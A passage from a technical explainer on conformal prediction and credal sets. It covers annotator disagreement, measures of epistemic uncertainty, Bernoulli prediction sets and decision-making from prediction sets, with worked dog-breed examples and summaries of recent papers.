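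Few datasets have 100 annotators per item, especially when the annotators must be specialists. Computation is also a limit. The researchers found the credal sets for ChaosNLI by checking about 20,000 distributions on a grid, but with ten classes, a grid in steps of one percentage point would have about four trillion.

### When the correct label is disputed

Annotator disagreement also affects ordinary prediction sets. Many datasets give each item the label that most annotators chose, and calibrating on these labels can overstate coverage. Suppose 60% of experts call every dog in some collection a husky and 40% call it a malamute. The set {husky} then contains the majority label 100% of the time, but a randomly chosen expert's label only 60% of the time.

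*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) found that using majority-vote labels led to severe under-coverage of critical medical conditions. A condition that a third of doctors suspect never wins the vote, so a prediction set can omit it without lowering the measured coverage. The paper proposes Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which draws each calibration item's label at random from its annotator distribution.

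With one label drawn per item, the usual proof gives coverage of at least 1 − α for a label drawn in the same way, but another draw could give a different prediction set. The method therefore repeats the draw m times and averages each label's m p-values. Averaging makes the prediction set more stable but weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α. On any event with probability a, a p-value has a mean of at least a/2, because in the worst case the event contains only the lowest p-values, spread evenly from 0 to a. The same bound holds for the average of m p-values. When the prediction set misses the label, that average is at most α, so if misses have probability a, then a/2 ≤ α and a is at most 2α. Stutz and colleagues can restore the 1 − α guarantee by estimating the distribution of the averaged p-values, which requires another split of the data.

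They also considered calibrating directly on annotator distributions but thought the resulting regions would be hard to interpret and use. Stutz later co-wrote two papers on such regions: the one with Javanmardi, and *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Caprio, Stutz and colleagues, 2025). The second paper proves that its regions are closed and convex, so they are credal sets.

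A conformal region has this shape if, for example, the score of a distribution is the average score of its labels, weighted by their probabilities under that distribution. The threshold then cuts the triangle of distributions along a straight line, and the region is everything on one side. If the labels have the probability score 1 − p, the average is the inner-product score from the ChaosNLI table. This score can produce odd regions. For a forecast of 55% husky and a threshold of 0.5, the credal set runs from 50% to 100% husky, so it includes complete certainty although the forecast is close to even. With a threshold of 0.4, the set is empty.

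The coverage guarantee in both approaches applies to the distribution that the engineer gets by combining the annotations. Weighting senior doctors more heavily, for example, changes that distribution.

Experts' labelling habits can also hide disagreement. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* used 1,256 images of galaxies classed as FRI (jets that fade away from the centre), FRII (bright spots at the ends of the jets) or hybrid. Eight astronomers added to the original labels, bringing the average to 4.7 per image. Several said they chose FRII when an image was too blurred to classify. The most ambiguous images could therefore have unanimous labels, which would make the calibrated threshold too low and the sets too small. Nobody can check the resulting coverage, because the galaxies' true classes are unknown.

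The astronomers drew 100 labels per calibration image and took each label's highest p-value instead of the average. This is equivalent to merging 100 prediction sets, and it keeps the 1 − α guarantee but makes the sets larger. Set size correlated at 0.30 with the entropy of the annotators' labels and at 0.15 with the entropy from a Bayesian network. Size was also unstable. Almost every set had one label at 84% coverage, but many had two or three at 85%. The astronomers suggest asking annotators how confident they are and using the answers as weights. Adding more annotators would not be enough to solve the problem if they all followed the same habit.

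### Is volume a measure of ignorance?

Comparing credal sets requires a measure of their size, and volume is an obvious choice. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier checked volume against seven properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have, most of them taken from earlier work. The table shows the results for two classes.

| Property | Requirement | Does volume meet it with two classes? |
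|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | The measure is never negative and has a fixed maximum | Yes |
| Continuity | Small changes to the set change the measure only slightly | Yes |
| Monotonicity | A set never scores lower than a set inside it | Yes |
| Consistency | The measure falls to zero as the lowest and highest probabilities of every event converge | Yes |
| Subadditivity | Uncertainty about two outcomes together is at most the sum for each | Yes |
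| Additivity | The two are equal when the outcomes are independent | In special cases |
| Invariance | Moving or rotating the set changes nothing | Yes |

With three classes, a credal set's volume can reach zero while much of the ignorance remains, as with the earlier learner that has ruled out only the samoyed. If the learner rules it out gradually, its credal set is a triangle that thins until only the edge between husky and malamute is left.

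If flat sets were measured by length instead of area, the measure would fall towards zero as the triangle became thinner, then jump up when it became a line. It would also break monotonicity, since a set could measure less than one of its subsets. A triangle with a base of 1 and a height of 0.1 has an area of 0.05, but its base alone has a length of 1. Sale and his co-authors also tried replacing the flat set with a full-dimensional one of equal size, but this had similar defects.

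Flat credal sets are common in practice. In the random-set example with exactly 10% for the samoyed, the credal set is a line segment, so its area is zero. The convex hull of five ensemble members has at most four dimensions, while the space of distributions over ten classes has nine, so the hull's volume is zero however much the members disagree.

Sale and colleagues warn that, even when a credal set has positive volume, small changes to its boundary affect that volume more as the number of classes grows. Shrinking the set by 5% in every direction removes 5% of its volume with two classes, 37% with ten and more than 99% with a hundred. Since the exact boundary is often somewhat arbitrary, two methods that produce nearly the same set could give very different measures of ignorance.

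They mention two other measures that have some of the seven properties: the highest entropy in the set and the generalised Hartley measure. For a random set, the Hartley measure is

Σ m(A) log₂|A|,

where m(A) is the mass on a set A of |A| labels. Mass on a single label adds nothing, and mass on a larger set adds more. The table compares these measures with area and with the difference between the highest and lowest entropy, for credal sets over three breeds.

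| Credal set | Area | Highest entropy | Entropy difference | Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 50% husky, 50% malamute | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any mix of husky and malamute | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The random-set example | 0 | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| All distributions | 0.87 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The highest entropy in the set is the same for a toss of a coin known to be fair as for complete ignorance about which of two breeds is correct, because it measures total uncertainty. The difference between the highest and lowest entropy distinguishes the two cases, and so does the Hartley measure. But the Hartley measure uses a mass for every subset of labels, which is impractical with many classes.

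The entropy difference depends on where the credal set lies. An interval from 40% to 60% for husky has a difference of 0.03 bits, while one from 0% to 20% has a difference of 0.72 bits, although both are 20 percentage points wide. This explains a pattern in the ChaosNLI results, where sets of fixed radius showed low epistemic uncertainty only when aleatoric uncertainty was high. Javanmardi and his co-authors conclude that set size may not always reflect epistemic uncertainty, since a set in the middle of the triangle may represent less of it than a set of the same size near a corner.

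That conclusion conflicts with the invariance property, under which moving a credal set should not change its measured uncertainty. Manchingal and colleagues argue that a wider credal set means more ignorance. They measure width instead of volume, which avoids the problem with flat sets. The disagreement is partly about what the user wants to know. Length measures ignorance about the probability of "husky", and the entropy difference measures ignorance about how noisy the label is. A user deciding whether to buy more labels could reasonably care about either.

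### Testing whether the spread is right

The spread of a credal set or an ensemble can be measured sensibly and still not match the error of its forecasts. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test for this in problems with two classes. The test groups inputs so that each member gives the same forecast for every input in a group. It then compares the variance of the members' forecasts with their average squared distance from the true class frequency in the group. A predictor is epistemically calibrated if the two are equal in every group.

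An ensemble whose two members give "husky" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a variance of 0.16, as before. If half the dogs in the group are huskies, both members are 0.4 away from the true probability of 0.5, so the average squared distance is also 0.16 and the ensemble passes. If all the dogs are huskies, the average squared distance is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, and the ensemble fails.

In general, for a true frequency r,

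average squared distance = variance + (r − mean forecast)².

The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the test only checks whether the mean forecast is right within each group. An ensemble whose members always agree can pass. The ensemble that gives 0.9 and 0.1 for thermal images of huskies fails, although its disagreement was a useful warning. Passing the test is evidence of good forecasts in finely divided groups, but it doesn't show that the spread represents ignorance. Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated predictor, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

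Hoarau ran the test on CIFAR-10, converted into ten two-class problems. Two methods that randomly switch off parts of a neural network, DropConnect and MC-Dropout, did well. Random forests did worst, followed by Bayesian logistic regression, which had been almost perfectly calibrated on simulated data that matched its assumptions.

The two terms on the right of the formula also appear in a 2026 position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, which divides epistemic uncertainty into variance and bias. In the example where every dog is a husky, the variance is 0.16 and the squared bias is 0.25. An ensemble's disagreement measures only the variance, and the paper argues that widely used methods are incomplete because they can't estimate the bias.

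Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues published a test in 2025 that applies more directly to credal sets. It checks whether some mixture of the members' forecasts, which can vary from input to input, is calibrated. Such a mixture must exist if the credal sets contain the true distributions. It also exists for a predictor that always returns every possible distribution, so the test, like coverage for ordinary prediction sets, is informative only alongside a measure of the sets' size.

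## Converting between sets of distributions and sets of labels

Credal sets describe noise and ignorance separately, but most users need labels. A vet choosing a treatment, for example, wants a short list of breeds rather than a set of distributions. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues, 2025) converts a credal set into the smallest prediction set that reaches the target coverage under every distribution in the credal set. A conformal classifier's output can also be converted into a credal set by using its p-values as bounds on the label probabilities.

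### From distributions to labels

Suppose a learner has established that the probability of a husky is between 60% and 70%, of a malamute between 30% and 40%, and of a samoyed between 0% and 10%. The credal set is then a triangle with corners at the distributions (0.7, 0.3, 0), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4, 0).

The method gives each label k a probability bₖ of entering the prediction set and makes a separate random draw for each label. A single yes-or-no draw follows a Bernoulli distribution, so the researchers call the result a Bernoulli prediction set. Its expected size is Σbₖ. If the true label distribution is p, its coverage is Σbₖpₖ. The best set solves

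minimise Σbₖ, subject to Σbₖpₖ ≥ 1 − α at every corner p, with each bₖ between 0 and 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Only the corners of the credal set need checking, because every other distribution in the set is a weighted average of the corners, and its coverage is the same weighted average of their coverages.

For the three corners and a 90% target, the conditions are

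0.7h + 0.3m ≥ 0.9,

0.6h + 0.3m + 0.1s ≥ 0.9,

0.6h + 0.4m ≥ 0.9,

where h, m and s are the probabilities of including the husky, the malamute and the samoyed. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Setting h and m to 1 and s to 0 gives exactly 0.9. Lowering m would require raising s by three times as much, and lowering h would require raising s by six times as much, so neither change can make the set smaller. The answer is {husky, malamute}, with no randomness and a size of 2.

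The table compares this set with the ones that a single distribution would give.

| Distribution used | Expected size | Lowest coverage in the credal set |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) only | 1.67 | 80% |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) only | 1.75 | 82.5% |
| Average of the three corners | 1.80 | 84% |
| All three corners | 2.00 | 90% |

With a single distribution, the linear program gives the same inclusion probabilities as the randomised cumulative rule. For (0.7, 0.3, 0), it always includes the husky and includes the malamute with probability 2/3. This gives the required coverage if the distribution is right, but coverage falls to 80% if the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Averaging the corners of the set of distributions first doesn't solve this problem.

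Enlarging a credal set adds conditions to the program, so the expected size of the Bernoulli set cannot shrink. Applying the cumulative rule to the average distribution does not guarantee this. In an example with three classes, Javanmardi and colleagues replace a credal set with a smaller one inside it. The expected size of the Bernoulli set falls from 2.49 to 2.28, but the size under the cumulative rule rises from 2 to 2.23 because the new average is less certain.

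The difference also appeared in a simulation with 1,000 credal sets over five classes. Each credal set was built from ten random distributions, and the true distribution was a random mixture of those ten. The Bernoulli sets had coverage of at least 90% in every case. The cumulative rule applied to the average produced smaller sets, but their coverage was below 90% in a substantial fraction of cases.

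### Ignorance does not always enlarge the set

The thermal image has a much larger credal set than the blurred photo, but its Bernoulli prediction set has the same expected size. For the thermal image, the corners of the credal set are certainty of a husky and certainty of a malamute, so the prediction set must include each breed with probability 0.9, which gives an expected size of 1.8 labels. For the blurred photo, the corners are 49% and 51% husky. Adding the conditions at these two corners shows that the inclusion probabilities must again sum to at least 1.8, and including each breed with probability 0.9 is enough.

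The same happens with any number of classes. Including each label with probability 0.9 gives 90% coverage under every distribution, with an expected size of 0.9K for K classes. If the credal set contains the uniform distribution, no smaller expected size can guarantee 90% coverage. The smallest expected size is therefore the same whether the uniform distribution is known to be correct or nothing is known about the distribution.

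Ignorance does enlarge the set when the forecast favours one label. If the probability of a husky is known to be exactly 90%, the husky alone gives 90% coverage. If the probability could be anything from 80% to 100%, the set must also include the malamute half the time to guarantee that coverage, which raises the expected size to 1.5.

The random draws also make individual sets less predictable. If two breeds are each included independently with probability 0.9, the set contains both 81% of the time, only one 18% of the time and neither 1% of the time.

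### When the credal set may be wrong

Coverage at every input depends on how reliable the credal sets are. Javanmardi and colleagues call a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution, and prove a different guarantee for each of three situations.

| Credal sets | What the user must have | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Valid at every input | Proof or assumption of validity | Coverage of at least 1 − α at every input |
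| Valid for at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs | Proof or assumption of that rate | Coverage of at least 1 − α for at least that fraction of inputs |
| Not verified | Calibration items with known label distributions | A new input has coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − β |

The first guarantee is consistent with the impossibility result for conditional coverage because it relies on an assumption about the data that no finite sample could establish. The second applies to credal sets that conformal calibration produces from annotator distributions. It is a worst-case guarantee, since a prediction set can reach the target even when the credal set it was derived from misses the true distribution.

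The third suits credal sets built from an ensemble, which may be too small. The method replaces 1 − α in the linear program with a setting λ and then calibrates λ. For each of n calibration items, it works out the coverage of the Bernoulli set under the item's annotator distribution. It then chooses the smallest λ at which at least

⌈(1 − β)(n + 1)⌉

items have coverage of 1 − α or more. This is conformal risk control with a loss of 1 for each item whose coverage falls short.

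With α and β both at 0.1, a new input has at least 90% coverage with probability at least 90%. As with marginal coverage, the inputs with lower coverage could all be of one kind. In the worst case, coverage is exactly 90% with probability 90% and zero otherwise, so the average coverage is only 81%.

### Tests on annotated data

The researchers trained ensembles of 20 networks, dropped the eight members furthest from the average and used the convex hull of the other twelve as the credal set. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 (with the annotations from CIFAR-10H), the sentence pairs in ChaosNLI, and QualityMRI, a set of 310 magnetic resonance images whose quality several radiologists had judged. The table shows the share of inputs with at least 90% coverage, followed by the expected set size in brackets. Both α and β were 0.1.

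| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ChaosNLI (3 classes) | QualityMRI (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli sets, uncalibrated | 52% (1.09) | 61% (2.00) | 33% (1.36) |
| Bernoulli sets, calibrated | 90% (1.45) | 91% (2.40) | 94% (1.93) |
| Cumulative rule on the average, uncalibrated | 48% (0.99) | 44% (1.77) | 17% (1.24) |
| Cumulative rule on the average, calibrated | 90% (1.40) | 91% (2.39) | 94% (1.93) |

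On CIFAR-10, the uncalibrated Bernoulli sets contained the true label 90% of the time on average, yet almost half of the images had coverage below 90%. Many of those shortfalls may be slight. If every ensemble member gives "cat" probability 1 for an image, the linear program includes "cat" with probability 0.9 and never includes another label. If one annotator in fifty said "dog", coverage is 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%, and the image counts as a failure just as it would with zero coverage.

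Calibration fixes the shortfalls and makes the sets only modestly larger, but it removes most of the reason for using the credal set. The cumulative rule, given only the ensemble's average and calibrated in the same way, did about as well on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 its sets were slightly smaller, although the difference is within the variation between random splits. Javanmardi and colleagues argue that averaging discards the information about ignorance, so sets built from the average do not adapt to it in the same principled way. In these tests, that adaptation brought no measurable benefit once both methods were calibrated.

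Calibration needs many annotations per item, and treating a single label as if all annotators had agreed on it is an unreliable substitute. On ChaosNLI, the single label worked nearly as well as many annotations, with 90% of inputs reaching the target. On QualityMRI, 77% reached it, and on CIFAR-10 only 52% did, the same share as without calibration. The classifier was probably accurate enough on CIFAR-10 that its sets already included the single label with the required probability, so calibration did not enlarge them.

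Another route is to calibrate the credal sets first and then solve the linear program at 90%. The researchers did this with total variation, the distance used earlier to build credal sets around a forecast. On CIFAR-10, credal sets that contained 90% of the annotator distributions led to prediction sets with 6.55 labels on average, compared with about 1.4 from calibrating the prediction sets directly. Calibrating the credal sets first makes the prediction sets larger than necessary because it requires the credal set to contain the annotator distribution even where the prediction set would have been good enough without it.

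The sets can be large even when the classifier gives one label a probability of 1. If the calibrated distance is 0.25, the credal set then allows a probability of 25% for any one of the other nine labels. To keep coverage at 90%, the prediction set must include each of those nine with probability 0.6, which makes 6.4 labels on average. If the distance were 0.1 or less, one label would be enough. This sensitivity to the distance explains how accepting credal sets that contained only 80% of the distributions could cut the average size from 6.55 to 1.72, with 93% of images still reaching the coverage target.

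On the other two datasets, which have fewer classes, the first route gave sets about as large as a user who knew nothing would need. The average size was 2.69 on ChaosNLI, where that user would need 2.70, and 1.80 on QualityMRI, the same as that user would need.

### Noisy images

Ignorance should matter more when the images differ from the training data. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore added random noise to the CIFAR-10 images after calibrating on clean ones. The table again shows both the share of images with at least 90% coverage and the expected set size.

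| Noise level | Bernoulli, uncalibrated | Average, uncalibrated | Bernoulli, calibrated | Average, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% (1.63) | 54% (1.26) | 90% (2.59) | 90% (2.46) |
| 3 | 43% (2.08) | 35% (1.48) | 68% (3.52) | 68% (3.32) |
| 5 | 32% (2.11) | 25% (1.45) | 57% (3.57) | 57% (3.30) |

Without calibration, the credal sets helped but made the prediction sets larger. With calibration, the two methods reached the target equally often, and the sets based on the average were a little smaller. The guarantee doesn't apply to noisy images, since they are not exchangeable with the clean ones. Both methods fell far short of the target at the higher noise levels.

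The credal sets also did not grow enough to match the increase in errors. Between levels 3 and 5, the average coverage of the calibrated Bernoulli sets fell from 77% to 67%, but their size barely changed. The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer, and a linear program that uses only their forecasts cannot detect the mistake.

### From p-values to distributions

The reverse conversion needs no ensemble and no extra annotations. Cella and Martin showed in 2022 that the p-values from full conformal prediction define a credal set. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, extended the result to the split version and used it to measure uncertainty. The conversion has three steps:

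1. Compute the conformal p-value of every label and raise the largest one to 1.
2. For any group of labels, take the largest p-value in the group as an upper limit on the group's probability.
3. Collect all the label distributions that respect every limit.

The first step is necessary because the probabilities of all labels must add up to 1. If the largest p-value were 0.3, the limit for the whole list would be 30%, and no distribution could satisfy it.

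In the earlier example with nine calibration scores, the forecast for husky, malamute, Akita and shiba inu was (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) for photograph A and (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) for photograph B. The p-values were (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for A and (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) for B. At α = 0.1, both photographs get the set {husky, malamute}.

Raising the husky's p-value to 1 gives (1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) for A. The credal set for A therefore allows at most 20% for the malamute, at most 10% for the Akita and shiba inu combined, and at most 20% for all three combined. That leaves 80% to 100% for the husky. For B, the husky's range is 70% to 100%.

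The original prediction set can be recovered from the credal set, because Chau and colleagues prove that it is the smallest set of labels to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − α. For photograph A, every distribution in the credal set gives the two breeds outside {husky, malamute} a total of at most 10%, so it gives the pair at least 90%. The linear program for Bernoulli sets returns the same pair when given this credal set and a 90% target.

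But this credal set does not estimate where the true label distribution lies. The classifier's forecast for photograph A, 55% husky, is outside the set's range of 80% to 100%. If that forecast is correct, the true distribution is outside the set too. In general, the credal sets cannot be valid at every input. If they were, ordinary conformal sets would have 90% coverage at every input, which is impossible unless they return nearly all the labels.

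The limits do have a guarantee on average. If a user lists, for each new photograph, every group of labels whose limit is 5% or less, the true breed will belong to one of those groups for at most 5% of photographs. This follows from ordinary coverage, since the limit for a group is at least as high as the p-value of each label in it.

### Measuring the size of the credal set

Chau and colleagues summarise the credal set with a single number, such as the largest gap between the upper and lower limits on the probability of any group of labels. This largest gap equals the second-largest p-value. For any group, either the group or its complement contains the top label and so has an upper limit of 1. The gap is therefore the upper limit for the other side, whose highest possible value is the second-largest p-value. The largest gap is 0.2 for photograph A and 0.3 for B, so B is more uncertain even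 though both have the same prediction set at α = 0.1.

The Hartley measure uses all the p-values. It averages the logarithm of the set size over every error level from 0 to 1:

Hartley measure = ∫₀¹ log₂|C_α| dα,

where C_α is the prediction set at level α after raising the largest p-value to 1. For photograph A, the set has four labels up to α = 0.1, two labels from there to 0.2 and one label above that. The measure is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.3 bits. For photograph B, the set keeps two labels up to α = 0.3, which gives 0.4 bits.

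This equals the Hartley measure for random sets described earlier, with a mass of 0.8 on the husky, 0.1 on the pair and 0.1 on all four breeds. Conformal sets are nested, so at most K sets have mass, which makes the sum easy to compute even with thousands of classes.

Replacing the logarithm with other functions of set size gives other summaries. Counting the labels beyond the first gives the fuzziness, which is the sum of all the p-values except the largest. Recording only whether the set has more than one label gives the second-largest p-value again. The table includes photograph C from the earlier example, which had a flat forecast of (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20) and four p-values of 0.2.

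| Photograph | Second-largest p-value | Hartley measure | Fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Photograph C has the least certain forecast, but judged by the second-largest p-value it is only as uncertain as A and less uncertain than B. All four labels for C fitted poorly, with p-values of 0.2. The first step of the conversion raises one of these values to 1, which makes that label look like a strong favourite. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that this step removes the empty sets that could have signalled an unusual input. It leaves every other prediction set unchanged, and it can only increase coverage.

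### Total or epistemic uncertainty?

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Chau and colleagues called these numbers measures of epistemic predictive uncertainty. They argued that a conformal classifier implicitly treats every distribution in the credal set as plausible, and that epistemic uncertainty is the difficulty of predicting when several models are plausible. They contrasted this with Sale and colleagues' definition of ignorance as the distance between a model and the truth. The truth is unobservable, whereas the p-values are available for every input.

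The later version, titled *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, instead calls the quantity total conformal uncertainty. It explains that the values reflect variation in the labels, errors in the model and limited calibration data, all measured through the chosen score. The credal set doesn't isolate any one of these.

An extreme case shows why the change was needed. Suppose every photograph is like the blurred one and the classifier correctly gives each breed 50%. With the probability score, all calibration scores are 0.5, and so are the scores of both labels for any new photograph. Both p-values are therefore 1, which puts the second-largest p-value at its maximum, and the credal set contains every distribution from 0% to 100% husky. Yet the classifier's probabilities are already correct, and more training or calibration data would change nothing.

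A credal set made from p-values can therefore be wide because of noise alone, whereas the blurred photo in the opening table has a narrow one.

### Declining uncertain images

A measure of uncertainty that mixes noise with ignorance can still be useful, since either can make a prediction wrong. In the abstention tests, the classifier declined to classify the images that a measure ranked as most uncertain and classified the rest. The researchers averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0% to 90%.

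The February version compared its measures only with set sizes at five error levels, using the APS score. On CIFAR-100, the second-largest p-value gave an average accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 86.8% for the best of the set sizes. The paper also tested active learning, where a program repeatedly selects the most uncertain unlabelled example and requests its label. After 300 requests on a dataset of printed letters, a random forest reached 82.0% accuracy using the second-largest p-value and 81.3% using the best set size. Set sizes were often tied, particularly with ten classes, so they ranked examples poorly.

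The later version added a more demanding comparison with measures taken directly from the classifier's forecast. The table shows average accuracy as a percentage for four datasets. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, and the ImageNetV2 results are for the more accurate of two networks.

| Measure of uncertainty | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley measure, probability score | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
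| Second-largest p-value, probability score | 86.29 | 97.69 | 83.46 | 86.17 |
| Best of three set sizes, probability score | 86.08 | 95.96 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| Hartley measure, RAPS score | 87.08 | 94.53 | 84.87 | 84.88 |
| 1 − highest probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |
| Second-highest probability | 86.29 | 97.68 | 83.46 | 86.17 |
| Entropy of the forecast | 87.31 | 95.10 | 85.05 | 85.14 |

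With the probability score, the Hartley measure beat the best set size on all four datasets. It also clearly beat the highest probability on Caltech-101 and ImageNetV2, matched it on CIFAR-100 and was slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. With the weaker ImageNetV2 network, it scored 79.12, compared with 79.39 for the highest probability.

The gains may come from p-values reducing the influence of the long tail of unlikely classes. A label with a tiny probability has a very high score, which few calibration examples reach, so its p-value is close to zero and adds little. Entropy includes hundreds of small probabilities, and it did much worse than the Hartley measure on the two datasets where the gains were largest.

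The second-largest p-value performed almost exactly like the second-highest probability, because the probability score gives higher p-values to more probable labels and calibration only changes the scale and adds some ties. Both measures did badly with the weaker ImageNetV2 network, at 74.51. When a forecast is spread over many classes, even the second-highest probability is low, so the image looks easy, as happened with Photograph C.

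With the other scores (APS, RAPS and SAPS), plain maximum probability beat every summary of the credal set on all seven combinations of dataset and network. It was also better at identifying wrong answers. This is easy to explain for SAPS, a variant that uses only the highest probability and the order of the labels. Its p-values contain no information about the probabilities beyond the highest one, and random tie-breaking adds noise to that.

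These comparisons used one trained network for each combination, with ten random splits into calibration and test images, so they provide little evidence about how retraining would change the rankings. On some datasets, the choice of conformal score mattered more than the choice of summary. On ImageNetV2, switching from the probability score to RAPS lowered the Hartley measure's result by more than three points, below the result for the highest probability.

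The later version also tests the summaries on corrupted images and images from unfamiliar sources. With the probability score, no summary can distinguish the blurred photo from the thermal image, because their forecasts are identical. The summaries can therefore detect a shift only when the forecast becomes less certain on unfamiliar images, and for many classifiers this happens only some of the time.

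### Why the method fails for regression

For continuous outcomes, Chau and colleagues prove that the usual scores give every input the same uncertainty. The earlier dog-weight example had nine calibration errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 kg. If the predicted weight is 40 kg, a candidate weight of 45 kg has an error of 5 kg. One calibration error is at least that large, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2. For a puppy with a predicted weight of 3 kg, a candidate weight of 8 kg also has an error of 5 kg and a p-value of 0.2. The curve of p-values has the same shape for both dogs, but is centred at 40 kg for the first and 3 kg for the puppy.

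Scaling each residual by the expected error changes the width of the p-value curve but not its heights. If the expected error is 4 kg for adults and 0.4 kg for puppies, a weight 5.6 kg above an adult's predicted weight has the same p-value as one 0.56 kg above a puppy's. Both curves fall from 1 at the prediction through the same steps, so any summary that depends only on the heights of these steps is the same for every dog.

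The argument applies to any standard regression score, which is zero at the prediction and rises continuously without limit, so for every possible rank among the calibration scores, some candidate outcome has a score with that rank. Classification has only a few labels, and the ranks of their scores depend on the image. Regression regions can still differ in length between inputs, but the difference comes from the model or its estimate of σ(x), both of which are fixed before calibration. This is why methods such as CREDO need a separate estimate of ignorance to widen their intervals where data are scarce.

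The theorem doesn't apply to every measure or score. A measure in kilograms, such as the average length of the region over all error levels, differs between inputs, but the differences would come from the model's predicted error rather than anything learned in calibration.

The result can also fail for scores with a limited range. In conformalised quantile regression, the weight at the midpoint of the estimated interval has the lowest possible score, which is −4.5 for an interval from 35 to 44 kg. If some calibration scores are lower than that, no candidate weight reaches the highest p-values, while an input with a wider interval may have candidates that do. The February version lists this score among those its theorem covers, but strictly the result holds only at error levels where the region is not empty.

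A score based on estimated density makes the p-value curves for the two dogs differ more. The first dog's normal distribution has a standard deviation of 5 kg and a peak density of 0.08 per kilogram, while the second dog's has a standard deviation of 10 kg and a peak of 0.04. Every candidate weight for the second dog therefore looks at least as unusual as a candidate for the first dog with a density of 0.04, so the two curves have different heights. Chau and colleagues suggested that density level sets might avoid the theorem, and left them for future work. The differences would again reflect the spread of the predicted distribution, which is mostly noise for a well-trained model.

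## Whether prediction sets improve decisions

When someone has to choose one diagnosis or treatment, a prediction set is only an intermediate step. Whether it improves that choice depends on what the person wants to achieve, what else they know and how they interpret the set.

### Which decision-makers should want a set

Suppose a vet has to choose a drug for a dog of uncertain breed. The strong drug works best for huskies and malamutes but is dangerous for collies, while the mild drug is safe for all three. The table gives the loss for each combination of drug and breed.

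| Drug | Husky | Malamute | Collie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Mild | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A classifier gives correct probabilities of 66% for husky, 30% for malamute and 4% for collie. A vet who wants the lowest expected loss chooses the mild drug, which has an expected loss of 4.04, compared with 4.30 for the strong drug. If the probabilities were instead 67% for husky and 3% for collie, the vet would choose the strong drug, with an expected loss of 3.30 compared with 4.03. The smallest set with 95% coverage is {husky, malamute} in both cases, so the vet can't choose the right drug from the set alone and needs the probabilities.

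*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the probabilities only need to be calibrated, not exactly right for each dog. Calibration means that among all inputs with the same forecast, each label occurs as often as predicted. Treating a calibrated forecast as correct gives the highest expected utility of any rule that uses only the forecast. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the amount of data needed for calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

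Kiyani and colleagues show that prediction sets suit a different goal, maximising the value at risk, which is the highest utility that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Expressed as a loss, it is the lowest limit that the loss stays within with that probability. At α = 0.05, the limit is 1 for the strong drug and 4 for the mild drug, so a vet with this goal chooses the strong one.

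Someone who has only the set should pick the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is best. For {husky, malamute}, that is again the strong drug. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, no rule based only on the sets has a better guarantee across all data distributions consistent with marginal coverage.

A well-chosen prediction set contains all the information a decision-maker needs to get the best utility guarantee that holds with probability 1 − α. Suppose someone knows the whole data distribution and has found the best policy. For each input x, the policy specifies an action a(x) and a utility level ν(x), and the action yields at least ν(x) with probability 1 − α on average over inputs. Let C(x) contain every outcome for which a(x) yields at least ν(x). C(x) then contains the true outcome with probability 1 − α, and the worst case for a(x) within the set is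 at least ν(x). Someone who sees only C(x) and picks the action with the best worst case can therefore guarantee at least as much utility with the same probability.

The best set for a decision can be large. If twenty breeds all need the same dose, the set can list all twenty without affecting the choice. The best sets also don't always shrink steadily as α rises, so thresholding a single score doesn't produce them in general. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates these sets from a model's probabilities and calibrates one parameter that controls how much coverage each input gets. In their experiments on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety. Its guarantee is marginal, like that of ordinary coverage, so it holds on average across inputs but not necessarily for each one.

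Value at risk is an odd kind of caution, because it ignores how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. The vet would choose the strong drug even if its cost for a collie were a million. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution that gives the set a probability of at least 1 − α. That distribution puts 1 − α on the worst label in the set and, if some label outside is worse, α on the worst of those. The loss of an action is then

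worst loss inside + α · max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside).

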